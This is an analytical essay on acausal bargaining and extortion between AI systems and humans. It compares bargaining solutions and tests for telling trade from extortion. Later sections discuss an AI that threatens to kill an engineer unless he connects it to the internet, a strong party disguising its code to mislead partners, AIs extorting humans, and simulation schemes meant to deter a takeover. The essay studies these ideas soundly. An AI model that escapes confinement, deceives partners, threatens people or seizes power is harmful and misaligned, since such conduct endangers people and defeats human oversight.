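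Neither player in Nash's 1953 game can predict the other. In Slepnev's game, a human and a perfect predictor each write down a number. The Nash solution would give them 5 each, yet the human gets 9. Nash's axioms pick out a fair-looking split for parties trying to agree on one, but they don't show that a party able to commit to a split better for itself would accept the fair-looking one.

### Why size isn't bargaining power

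The strong party's 100 units have no effect on the Nash solution, because the formula uses only gains over the disagreement point. If the strong party had a million units, it would end with about 1,000,001.05, and the weak party would still end with 2.43. If it had only 4 units, and so was no richer than the weak party, they would still exchange 2.52 units for 1.48. Extra wealth makes possible only deals in which the strong party gives up more than it could get back, and it would refuse these.

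The weak party's wealth, by contrast, determines the size of the deal. In this example, the weak party hands over about 63% of its resources and receives an amount equal to 37% of them in the other region, as long as the strong party has enough to provide that. Doubling the weak party's resources from 4 to 8 units doubles both sides of the exchange. The strong party's gain is always about 26% of the weak party's resources. For a strong party with a million units, a gain of 1.05 may not be worth the trouble of working out the deal, so great wealth could prevent a trade even though it doesn't affect the terms.

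The weak party gives more units than it gets because of how quickly its returns diminish, or how curved its utility is. Kıbrıs shows the effect in a negotiation over a tariff between 0 and 1, where one side wants it high and the other wants it low. If both sides have linear utility, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the utility of the side that wants a high tariff is instead the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to one third, or to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both solutions, a party gets more when its opponent's utility is more curved.

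In the example, the weak party's curvature leads to poor terms, but the deal is only possible because of that curvature. If the weak party also valued its good linearly, moving units between regions would gain it nothing and there would be no surplus to divide.

Now suppose the strong party also has diminishing returns, valuing its good as the square root of the amount in each region. Its payoff without a deal is 10. Under the Nash solution, it gives about 14.7 units for 3.4, which raises its payoff to 11.1 and gives the weak party a payoff of 4.6. If it had 10,000 units, it would give about 146 for 3.9, so the strong party's size does affect this deal, but in the weak party's favour.

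The disagreement point matters at least as much. If, in the example with the linear strong party, three of the weak party's four units would spoil before it could use them without a deal, its fallback is 1 instead of 2. Under the Nash solution, the weak party now gives 3 units for 1, so the strong party gets 102 and the weak party gets 2. The weak party still does better than its new fallback, but no better than it could have done alone if nothing had spoiled. A strong party could therefore improve its terms by making the weak party's fallback worse, which is why threats matter.

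The strong party might instead reject the symmetry axiom. Nash assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and fully knew each other's preferences, and a superintelligence dealing with humans would dispute both assumptions. If the parties drop symmetry but keep the other axioms, they get weighted Nash solutions, in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the strong party would get 101.80 and the weak party 2.10.

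But the weights need a justification. In the standard model of alternating offers, the more patient party has more bargaining power because it loses less by waiting. This reason doesn't apply to agents who exchange no offers, since they don't wait for anything. Treutlein describes another basis for the weights, which comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's work on bargainers who are unsure whom they face. Under their axioms, each type of agent has a weight equal to its prior probability. A common type would then have more bargaining power than a rare one, even if the rare one were richer.

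The number of agents who share a goal can have a similar effect. In another of Treutlein's examples, two agents have the same goal and a third has a different one. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the surplus equally between the two goals, whereas the Nash solution gives two thirds of it to the shared goal. He considers the Nash result fairer. The effect is large in the example with 100 and 4 units. If the 100 units belonged to 25 agents who shared the strong party's goal and had 4 units each, the Nash solution would give that goal 101.92 and leave the weak party with 2.04.

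100 units count for much more when 25 agents hold them than when one agent does. An AI that runs many copies of itself would have a reason to count each copy as a separate bargainer, while its partner would have a reason to count them all as one. The axioms don't determine which way of counting is right.

### Putting everyone's utilities on one scale

The parties could also divide the gains by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, though choosing the weights is difficult. This approach has some appeal, because Treutlein proves that agents with additive values can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome by all maximising the same weighted sum. When the set of possible outcomes has a smooth boundary, they can't reach one by maximising different sums. The parties could carry out the Nash deal by each maximising the strong party's payoff plus 2.43 times the weak party's.

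An obvious method is to scale each party's utility so that its worst attainable outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In the example, the strong party's payoff ranges from 0 to 104 and the weak party's from 0 to 12, so the parties would maximise

(strong party's payoff)/104 + (weak party's payoff)/12.

The weak party would then keep all 4 of its units for the good it values. The strong party would give up about 18.8 units and fall to about 81.2, while the weak party would rise to 6.33. The strong party would refuse, since it gets 100 by doing nothing. If it were richer, it would have to give up a larger share. With a million units, it would have to give up about 249,000, or nearly a quarter.

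Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) illustrates the problem with a slug that may own one leaf and a republic that rules a galaxy. If each party's utility is scaled from 0 to 1, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to making the slug happy. Armstrong points out that a powerful party wouldn't accept this. He also doubts it would be fair, because the republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals, each of whom would count for far less than the slug.

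More sophisticated scales can fail in the same way. Oesterheld suggested dividing each utility function by a measure of its variance, a method some philosophers favour because, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein objects with a two-player example. The first player can raise the second's utility by 3 by lowering its own by 1, and the second has nothing useful to offer in return. The two utility functions have the same variance, so maximising their normalised sum requires the first player to make the sacrifice, which leaves it worse off than with no deal.

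Treutlein requires every party to an acausal deal to expect a gain, because any party can decline. Equal influence may be a good aim for voters who have to live with the result. He applies the requirement to updateless agents as well, because even they have prior beliefs they can use to judge whether a trade is worthwhile. He would choose the deal first and then work out the corresponding weights.

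### Armstrong's alternative

Armstrong wanted a rule that reflects power, which he thinks the Nash solution ignores. The Nash solution would give the same answer even if one party controlled none of the decisions, provided that the possible payoffs and the disagreement point stayed the same. This matters less for two parties in separate regions, because if the weak party controls nothing in its region, it can't benefit the strong party and there is no surplus to split.

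His proposal, which he calls the "Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution", starts from the idea that each party offers influence over its decisions. He sets each party's utility at 0 for the disagreement point and at 1 for the outcome it would get if it also controlled all the other party's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum of these utilities. The republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so this scaling multiplies the republic's utility function by an enormous number. The slug would gain a galaxy from controlling the republic, so its utility function is divided by an enormous number, and the republic's preferences dominate the total.

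In the example with 100 and 4 units, control over the weak party would gain the strong party 4, and control over the strong party would gain the weak party 10. They would maximise

(strong party's gain)/4 + (weak party's gain)/10.

The strong party would get 103.92 and the weak party 0.40. This time the weak party would refuse, because it can get 2 by itself.

The table compares the rules when the strong party has 100 units and when it has a million. "Narrow" and "broad" refer to two versions of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the broad version, which Treutlein uses, a party's best possible payoff can come from an outcome that the other party would never accept.

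| Rule | Strong party's gain (100 units) | Weak party's payoff | Strong party's gain (a million units) | Weak party's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nash | 1.05 | 2.43 | 1.05 | 2.43 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, narrow | 1.04 | 2.43 | 1.04 | 2.43 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, broad | 0.29 | 2.72 | 0.003 | 2.83 |
| Sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | −18.8 | 6.33 | about −249,000 | 501 |
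| Mutual Worth | 3.92 | 0.40 | almost 4 | 0.004 |

The strong party's wealth doesn't affect how the gains are divided under the Nash solution or the narrow Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Under the broad version, greater wealth hurts the strong party, because the most the weak party could hope to get grows with everything the strong party owns. The strong party benefits from being richer only under Armstrong's rule, because the rule requires the weak party to give more than it would agree to.

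Armstrong knew that his rule could leave a party worse off. He argued that an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet should accept this, because it can expect to lose in some deals but gain more on average than under a rule that guarantees everyone a gain. A commenter replied that most agents have a rough idea of how powerful they are compared with their likely partners. The weak party in the example would lose nearly every time. Armstrong agreed that he was assuming maximum ignorance, and that agents who knew more would look for a rule that favoured them.

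One commenter on the post raises a more basic problem. Suppose Alice and Carol both have linear values, and Alice owns slightly more than Carol. Control over Carol is then worth slightly less to Alice than control over Alice is to Carol. The rule therefore gives Alice's utility slightly more weight, and Alice gets everything. If Carol had owned slightly more, she would have got everything. Another commenter points out that Alice might refuse a free gift that benefited both of them if it would leave Carol richer than Alice.

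Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum will usually pick one end of a straight line of options. He suggested that agents who dislike this could consider only deals that leave both parties better off. In the example with 100 and 4 units, the rule would then pick the least the weak party could accept, so the strong party would get 102 and the weak party 2. The strong party would take the entire surplus, and the weak party would have no reason to take part.

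Treutlein adds that every Pareto-optimal deal maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so maximising a sum isn't a special merit of Armstrong's rule. For two parties who can each walk away, the Nash solution seems the better choice. It doesn't reward size for its own sake, but it never leaves either party with a loss.

### When the parties get different answers

Even if both parties adopt the Nash solution, they have to apply it to the same facts. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that a party can exploit the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Mutual Worth solutions by lying about its preferences. A liar that knows what the other party wants can pick any outcome that both prefer to the disagreement point, and claim that it would rather have no deal than any other deal. That leaves the chosen outcome as the only one both parties would seem to accept.

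Agents without contact don't declare their preferences, but a strong party might arrange its code so that others misread it. If the weak party believed that its partner would reject anything less than 2.9 units for 1.1, it would accept those terms and end with 2.10, thinking it had done reasonably well. The weak party would have a much harder time deceiving a partner that could simulate it. Unequal ability to predict can therefore affect the split even when unequal wealth doesn't.

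They may also use different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that AI systems trained separately could follow incompatible norms for dividing gains, and finds that this is an obstacle especially in asymmetric bargaining problems. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy the symmetry axiom, so they give equal payoffs to parties in identical positions and can differ only when the parties' positions do. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how cooperation can break down between an agent that considers the Nash solution fair and one that prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky, even if both know all the payoffs. The table shows that two agents could disagree even when both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, if one uses the narrow version and the other the broad one.

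Both parties can still gain if they act on different deals. Suppose the strong party wrongly believes that the weak party's fallback is 1, so it gives 1 unit and expects 3. The weak party knows its fallback is 2, so it gives 2.52 units and expects 1.48. If each carries out its own part, the strong party gets 101.52 and the weak party 2.22, and both gain. In this example, no combination of Pareto-optimal deals that both would accept can leave either party worse off than with no deal, because the strong party always contributes between 1 and 2 units and the weak party between 2 and 3.

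Treutlein also describes a case in which a player can end up worse off than without a deal. Two players can each transfer utility at a constant rate of one for one, so many combinations of actions produce the Nash solution, in which each gets 1. If the first player gives itself 2 and takes 1 from the second, while the second gives each of them a half, the second ends with −0.5 instead of 0. He thinks such cases are unlikely in practice, because they require both players' options to form straight lines with exactly the same slope.

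Disagreement about what is fair is more dangerous when each party's giving depends on what the other would give. If the strong party will give 1 unit only to a partner that would give 3, and it predicts that the weak party would give 2.52, it gives nothing. The weak party expects this and gives nothing either, so they are back at 100 and 2. An agent could avoid this by accepting whatever its partner considers fair, but that would reward partners for holding self-serving ideas of fairness. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* calls for agents that can resist exploitation without letting cooperation collapse over such disagreements.

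Some proposals try to get parties to use the same rule. Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each player names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the game removes any outcome that gives a player more than it asked for, and the players apply their rules again to what is left. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to name the Nash solution. This is some reason to expect agents to converge on it, but in an acausal deal nobody is there to remove outcomes and start the next round. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* reports that agents do better in bargaining problems when they can switch between norms to suit the circumstances. But agents that never meet would have to guess which norm the other would switch to.

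Treutlein leaves open how much of the surplus would be lost if agents chose different bargaining solutions. Disagreement about what happens without a deal may be harder to resolve than disagreement about the solution, because the axioms of both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky take this disagreement point as given. Two agents could accept all of Nash's axioms and still compute different splits if one took "no deal" to mean that each party would pursue its own values and the other took it to mean something worse.

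## Where does trade end and extortion begin?

Suppose your neighbour plays loud music every evening and offers to turn it down for $10. He might love loud music and want $10 to make up for losing it, or he might not care for music at all and play it only so that people will pay him to stop. Either way, you can pay $10 or put up with the noise, but most people would call the first offer a trade and the second extortion.

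What "no deal" means affects how an acausal deal would divide the gains. If it means he makes noise, paying him to be quiet leaves both of you better off, so there is a surplus to share. If it means he stays quiet, the deal only moves $10 from you to him.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a similar case with money. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that would cost her $500 to press and would destroy all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. They are then in effect bargaining over how much Bob will pay her not to press it, and the payoffs have the same structure as in any other bargain.

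A rescue can even produce the same payoffs as extortion. Suppose Alice has $9,500 and Bob has $11,000, and a flood is about to sweep Bob's money away. Alice can save it by closing a floodgate, which would cost her $500, and she asks Bob for $2,000 to do so.

| | Bob refuses | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Alice's floodgate | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |

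The cases differ in what happens when Alice has no hope of being paid. Bob keeps his $10,000 in the button case but loses everything in the floodgate case. One could add this third outcome to the table, but people disagree about how to identify it.

### What would have happened otherwise

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off for accepting. Both definitions need a baseline. Kiener, in *Coercion*, traces most of the philosophical debate to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. Nozick described a statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, and a moral baseline, which is what morality requires.

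In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since he shouldn't beat the slave at all. Nozick considered it a threat because he thought the relevant baseline is the one the recipient prefers.

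Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which the statistical baseline applies under this rule. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant favour as well. Morality may require the dealer to sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is a threat.

Neither baseline works well for the two neighbours. If both have played music every night for a year, noise is what normally happens, so the racketeer's proposal counts as an offer merely because he has kept up the nuisance. By the moral baseline, both neighbours are threatening you if you have a right to quiet, and neither is if you don't. That baseline separates them only if a person's right to make noise depends on why he makes it. One account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* would treat both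 as coercive, because it covers any proposal to give up, for a fee, a habit that the other person strongly dislikes, even watching television.

Zimmerman agrees with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that the statistical baseline gives odd results, since it would mean that a shopkeeper who merely raised his prices was making a threat. Zimmerman thinks that in some cases it is better to ask what the target could have done if nobody had made the proposal. For the racketeer, this test works only if we imagine that his whole plan for making money never existed, because the stereo would still be on if he had merely never spoken to the target.

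He also objects to moral baselines in general. People have long argued about whether capitalist wage offers are coercive, believing the question was about freedom. If coercion depended on prior rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism was just, and then nobody would care whether the offers were coercive. Moral baselines also pose a more practical problem for distant agents, since a paperclip maximiser and a human civilisation share no morality from which they could separately derive the same disagreement point.

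Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with the general point that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on a choice of default. Armstrong draws extortion as a sequence of moves. The extorter either leaves things at the default or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down. To count as extortion, the situation must meet these conditions:

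- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter, but worse than the default for the victim.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and also worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

Alice's button meets all of these conditions. If Bob gives in, she has $11,000 instead of $10,000, and he loses $1,000. If she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

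The floodgate case doesn't meet these conditions, whichever default one chooses. If the default is the flood, paying leaves Bob better off than the default. If the default is that Alice closes the gate for nothing, she does better by letting the flood come ($9,500 against $9,000), so carrying out the "threat" costs her nothing. Ordinary haggling doesn't meet the conditions either, because each side threatens only to walk away, which returns the other side to the default.

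It is hard to get people to agree on the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans did in Turkey. In another of Armstrong's examples, two people will die unless they trade food for water. Neither would ever let that happen, so it is unclear whether it can count as the default. People often settle such questions by appealing to norms, but agents who have never met have no norms in common.

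*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a default that doesn't need them, which is what an agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. By this default, the music lover would play and the racketeer wouldn't, while Alice would leave her button alone but let the flood come. This gives the intuitive answer in all four cases. It also counts the slave owner's proposal as an offer, assuming that he beats the slave because he wants to.

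### A reputation for refusing

Another test is whether the target would want others to expect it to pay. According to a reply under *Implicit extortion*, a post about how learning systems give in to threats, you are worse off if others expect you to pay extorters and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. A commenter on Armstrong's diagram proposes the same test.

If Alice knows Bob would never pay, she has no reason to threaten him, and he keeps his $10,000. If she knows he would pay, he ends with $9,000. In the flood, Bob loses everything if he would never pay and ends with $9,000 if he would. The racketeer turns off his stereo if he knows nobody will pay, but the music lover keeps playing. A reputation for refusing wouldn't help the slave, because his owner would beat him anyway. This test therefore also gives a different answer from Nozick's.

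The test is more useful to a decision-maker than a baseline, because it identifies the proposals that the target would want a predictor to expect it to refuse. (It doesn't show whether a policy of refusing them would succeed.) But it also seems to count any price above the seller's minimum as extortion. Alice needs only a little over $500 to make closing the gate worthwhile. If she knew that Bob would pay at most $600, she would accept that, and he would end up with $10,400 instead of the $9,000 he has after paying $2,000. He therefore gains from a reputation for refusing to pay $2,000, which seems to make her price extortionate.

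One could instead compare accepting Alice's price with refusing every deal of this kind. By that comparison, the floodgate counts as a trade again, but someone has to decide which deals are of the same kind.

In other cases, the target has no right to what it wants. A woman would scratch and shout if a thief grabbed her purse. The thief would do better if everyone knew that he ignored such resistance, so the test implies that she is extorting good behaviour from him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* classifies responses like hers as retaliation, which harms both sides but happens only if the other side acts uncooperatively or harmfully first. The post suggests that people accept proportionate retaliation because its existence benefits most of them. But deciding who acted harmfully first requires a baseline.

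The test also fails if the extorter doesn't care about reputations. Suppose Alice threatens everyone she meets and presses the button on anyone who refuses, without considering who is likely to pay. A reputation for refusing would then ruin Bob, so the test would count his payment as trade. Another reply under *Implicit extortion* contrasts threats, which people make because they expect the target to respond, with rain, which falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella. Alice's threats are more like rain, since she makes them whether or not the target is likely to pay.

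An extorter doesn't have to state a demand. In the post's main example, a manipulator causes damage whenever the target doesn't pay. Suppose each payment is $100, and the manipulator spends $500 to cause $150 of damage. A learning system that has come to pay regularly, but skips one payment in ten to see what happens, will find that paying is cheaper. Over ten rounds the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500, for a profit of $400. The manipulator could also begin by rewarding payment and gradually switch to punishing refusal, and paying would have the same advantage for the system throughout.

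Extortion between agents without contact would have to be unspoken. The target would have to work out for itself that another agent would harm what it values if it didn't comply, and that that agent was responding to the target's policy and not just following other goals.

An agent that expects others to apply the test might also change its own preferences. If the racketeer trained himself to love loud music, he would play it even if nobody paid, and his threat would become an offer. To catch him, others would have to ask whether he would have trained himself had he known nobody would pay. Sometimes nobody made such a decision. Armstrong imagines photographers who happen to take pictures of adulterous couples and charge for suppressing them. Perhaps none of them set out to do this, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs.

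### Paying to do harm

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by how the target's situation changes. One could instead ask whether the proposer gives something up in order to cause harm. Alice does when she gives up $500 to press her button, and so does the racketeer when he sits through music he doesn't enjoy. The music lover gives up nothing by playing, and neither does Alice by letting the flood come.

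This test fits the view that extortion is wasteful, because the extorter spends resources only to improve its bargaining position. It also suits distant agents, who already have to estimate each other's goals and what each would give up by acting. But some extorters give up nothing. If Alice could press the button at no loss to herself, few people would consider her demand more acceptable. And some people who harm others at a loss to themselves aren't extorters, such as workers who lose their wages in a strike.

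The test can also depend on what counts as a cost. Zimmerman borrows an example from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop giving unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and would save money by stopping. But if he gives because he values the college more than the money, stopping is still a loss to him.

The table compares the tests. The second column uses the proposer's own interests as the baseline.

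| Case | What the proposer would do for its own ends | What morality requires | Whether a reputation for refusing helps the target | Whether the proposer pays to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music lover | Trade | Extortion if you have a right to quiet | Trade | Trade |
| Racketeer | Extortion | Extortion if you have a right to quiet | Extortion | Extortion |
| Alice's button | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
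| Button that costs nothing to press | Unclear, since she is indifferent | Extortion | Extortion | Trade |
| Alice threatens everyone regardless | Extortion | Extortion | Trade | Extortion |
| Alice's floodgate | Trade | Extortion if she has a duty to close it | Trade | Trade |
| Slave owner | Trade | Extortion | Trade | Trade |

### Choosing a worse disagreement point

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory to situations where threats matter. Each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. These choices set the disagreement point for the Nash solution, so each party picks the fallback that gets it a better deal, even if carrying it out would be bad for both. The threat point is the pair of choices at which neither party can get a better deal by changing only its own.

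Nash also derived this result from axioms. According to Treutlein, one of these axioms is that a party can't benefit from having fewer strategies. This axiom seems doubtful for agents that predict each other. In Slepnev's number game, a player who could write only 9 would do better against a perfect predictor than a player known to write 5 would.

In the earlier example, the strong party has 100 units and the weak party has 4, and their payoffs are 100 and 2 if they have no dealings. Suppose the strong party can spend 1 unit making something in its own region that the weak party hates, which lowers the weak party's utility by 2. If it commits to doing this unless they agree, the disagreement point becomes 99 and 0.

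As before, an efficient deal leaves y units of the weak party's good in each region, for payoffs of 104 − 2y and 2√y. The Nash solution now maximises

(5 − 2y) × 2√y,

which gives y = 5/6. The weak party hands over about 3.17 units and receives about 0.83. The strong party ends with 102.33 and the weak party with 1.83, compared with 101.05 and 2.43 if there is no threat. The weak party gains 1.83 over the disagreement point, but it would have had 2 if the strong party had never considered dealing with it.

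The threat doesn't have to be very efficient. In this example, it improves the strong party's terms if the strong party's loss from carrying it out is less than 2.43 times the weak party's loss. It leaves the weak party below 2 if the weak party's loss is greater than 1 plus half the strong party's loss.

| Fallback | Disagreement point (strong, weak) | Strong party's payoff | Weak party's payoff |
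|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own values | 100, 2 | 101.05 | 2.43 |
| The strong party spends 1 to cost the weak party 2 | 99, 0 | 102.33 | 1.83 |
| The same, but the weak party would retaliate and cost the strong party 3 more | 96, 0 | 101.33 | 2.31 |
| The weak party gives up 0.1 of utility to cost the strong party 4 | 96, 1.9 | 99.42 | 3.03 |

Once threats are allowed, the strong party's wealth can affect the terms, because a richer party can devote more resources to doing harm. But the last row shows that a poor party can also extort a rich one if it needs few resources to damage something the rich one cares about.

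Alice's demand for $1,000 is modest. If both sides accept her threat as the disagreement point, the Nash solution has Bob pay $4,750. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also gives Bob a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat would in effect cost her $2,500 and him $11,000, counting debts as negative money. The Nash payment then falls to $4,250, so being able to retaliate saves him $500.

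Treutlein gives another example where a threat leaves a player worse off than it would be without a deal. Two players get 3 each if each acts in its own interest, and the Nash solution with that as the disagreement point gives them 4 each. But one player can reduce the other's payoff to −3 by accepting a payoff of 2 itself. If this threat is the disagreement point instead, the Nash solution gives the threatener 4.75 and the threatened player 2.5. Treutlein proves that such outcomes can be dependency equilibria, so correlated reasoning doesn't rule out deals shaped by threats.

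He still doubts that the threat point is right for ECL. It requires a party to commit to something it would rather not do when the time comes, and he thinks rational agents should refuse to measure their gains from a point that someone else set by coercion. Nobody in ECL makes explicit threats, so threats should matter even less there than in ordinary bargaining, although he doesn't rule them out.

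The economists Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Agents without contact can do neither, so their result doesn't make such agents' threats more credible.

### Withheld help, confinement and simulations

Suppose the strong party threatens no harm but refuses to help unless the weak party gives it something in return. If helping would leave the strong party worse off, this is like the floodgate, and only the moral baseline could make it extortion. Some philosophers would still call the offer coercive if the weak party is desperate. Kiener describes Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg thinks this is coercive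 even though the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation. Zimmerman would call an offer coercive only if the proposer actively prevents the other from being better off, for example by offering someone a badly paid job while keeping them from finding work elsewhere.

But withholding help can also be extortion in the ordinary sense. Suppose Alice could close the gate for free, and the flood would cost her $500 if she left it open. She would then close it for her own sake, so if she refused until Bob paid, she would be giving up $500 to harm him. Similarly, a strong party's own work might produce a by-product that is useful to the weak party. If the strong party went to the trouble of suppressing the by-product until the weak party paid, that would be extortion, even if the weak party had no right to it.

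A weak party can also refuse to release something, as Soares's humans do when they keep an AI in a box until it promises them part of the universe. They have their own reasons to keep the box shut, and they would still keep the AI inside if it had a reputation for refusing every deal. Both points suggest that their offer is a trade. But the humans are preventing the AI from being better off, so on Zimmerman's account the offer might be coercive, and if the AI has a moral claim to freedom, they are holding it for ransom.

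Whether a deal counts as trade or extortion may change if the AI's makers built it in order to bargain with it. A paperclip maximiser that gets 0.1% of the universe for its services still does better than if nobody had built it. An AI that suffers in confinement might have done better if its makers had known in advance that it would never agree to a deal, because they might not have built it. In that case, the makers resemble a racketeer who creates a nuisance so that he can sell relief from it.

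The AI could make demands of its own. In a scenario from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an AI tells an engineer to connect it to the internet and says it will kill him if it has to take over by other means. The post assumes that the AI would otherwise let him live, so this is a threat. If it would otherwise kill everyone, the same message would be an offer to spare him.

Simulations are harder to classify because the AI never asked anyone to run them and can't avoid the possibility of being in one. Matolcsi's scheme is a trade for an AI that cares only about how many planets it controls. If the humans knew that such an AI would refuse to spare people, they would offer it nothing, and it would keep the one planet it might have given up. If they knew that it would accept, it could expect to gain more planets than it lost, provided that humans win often enough.

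It is less clear whether Nelson's earlier scheme is trade or extortion, because his AI cares about its own reward signal. Without the scheme, the AI exists only if Bob wins the coin toss, and then gets a reward of 1. If it cooperates with the scheme, it exists whoever wins, and gets 0.999 either way. If the AI averages its reward over the situations in which it exists, the scheme lowers that average from 1 to 0.999. By that calculation the scheme is extortion, and the AI would have done better with a reputation for refusing. But if the AI adds up its expected reward over both results of the toss, the scheme is a trade that raises the total from 0.5 to 0.999.

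Matolcsi's variant for an AI that mainly wants to survive comes closer to a threat. Such an AI would be safe if nobody simulated it, but the simulations make its survival depend on handing over power. If it has even a slight use for the universe it gives up, and doesn't value extra copies of itself, it ends up worse off than if the simulators had left it alone.

The AI might also be extorting the humans who pay it. An AI that would use Earth's matter for paperclips resembles the music lover, since it gives up something it wants by sparing people. But an AI with no use for Earth might threaten its inhabitants only because humans in other worlds would pay to save them, or even create people in order to threaten them. Humans would then do better if AIs knew that humans never paid for such threats. Humans could tell the two kinds of AI apart by simulating how each behaves when convinced that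 nobody will ever pay, provided that it doesn't suspect the reason for the test.

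## Does refusing or committing first help the weak or the strong?

A policy of never paying can protect Bob from Alice's button, because she has no reason to threaten someone she knows will refuse, though he doesn't have to refuse every time. Alice gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. If he pays with probability p, the threat earns her 1,000p − 500(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above one third. For a threat that demands d and costs c to carry out, the threshold is c/(c + d). The cheaper the threat is to carry out, the more often its target has to refuse, and if it costs nothing, the target can deter it only by never paying.

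Refusing works only if Alice can tell how Bob will respond. Suppose she predicts correctly with probability a, threatens only people she expects to pay, and always presses the button if they don't. If Bob is someone who pays, she threatens him with probability a, and he loses $1,000 each time. If he is someone who refuses, she threatens him by mistake with probability 1 − a, and he loses all of his $10,000. Refusing is better for him on average when

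10,000(1 − a) < 1,000a,

so she has to be right more than 91% of the time. If she asked for only $100, she would have to be right more than 99% of the time. A small demand backed by a severe threat is therefore especially hard to refuse, and a strong party is well placed to make one. But a strong party is often a good predictor too, and the better it can read a weak party, the safer it is for the weak party to refuse.

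Alice also has to care about the result. Suppose everyone who meets Bob would threaten him if he were known for paying. If he were known for refusing, only a fraction f would threaten him, and they would press the button even when he refused. Paying loses him $1,000 per meeting and refusing loses him $10,000f on average, so he should refuse only if f is less than one in ten.

### Punishing copies of an AI

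In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers an AI that cares only about keeping its own reward signal at 1 and would use the whole universe to protect it. The humans want half the universe, so they announce that if they survive in a few lucky worlds, they will run an enormous number of copies of the AI and set the reward to 0 for any copy that tries to betray them.

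This resembles Nelson's deterrence scheme, in which a friendly AI would switch off a rogue AI that mistreated people. Soares classifies the humans' plan as a threat because they would spend resources to harm the AI solely to change its behaviour. He thinks an LDT agent would ignore it. If the AI gives in to threats, others will threaten it, and it ends up in a universe with many copies that get an average reward of 0.5. If it doesn't, nobody has a reason to run the copies, and there is probably just one AI, with a reward of 1.

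The humans could object that they will run the copies anyway. The AI would then do worse by refusing, because so many copies would get nothing. Soares replies that running them would be a poor use of the survivors' resources, since it wouldn't change anything. He accepts that an LDT agent could give in to people foolish enough to run the copies anyway, but only if giving in wouldn't encourage anyone else to exploit the AI.

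Soares expects that an AI that gave in to anyone who seemed too irrational to deter would give other agents a reason to become irrational. An alien that would normally abandon a useless threat could alter its own mind so that it carried out the threat regardless, then hide the evidence. He says such aliens would "lobotomize themselves" if this let them take the AI's resources.

Even if the AI could tell that the humans had always been this irrational, Soares strongly suspects that it wouldn't give in. For the threat to count, the survivors would have to establish with certainty that the AI ignores threats, and punish the copies anyway. People who make the threat because it might work don't meet this condition. And if the survivors would punish the copies whatever the AI did, it would gain nothing by cooperating.

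Soares isn't sure that an AI would refuse a species that punishes betrayal because it evolved to, rather than to influence anyone. But other species might claim to have evolved the same way, and if evolved aliens are common, giving in to all of them could use up most of the AI's universe.

How well this argument works depends on the number of imitators, which Soares can only guess at. Suppose giving in would attract M imitators for every genuine punisher. Imitators and punishers each demand d, and a genuine punisher does h of harm if the AI refuses. For each genuine punisher, the AI loses h by refusing and d(1 + M) by giving in, so refusing is better when M is greater than h/d − 1. Soares's humans demand half of the AI's reward and threaten to take nearly all of it, so about one imitator per genuine punisher is enough. If they demanded only a millionth, it would take about a million. The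 case for refusing is therefore much weaker when the demand is small.

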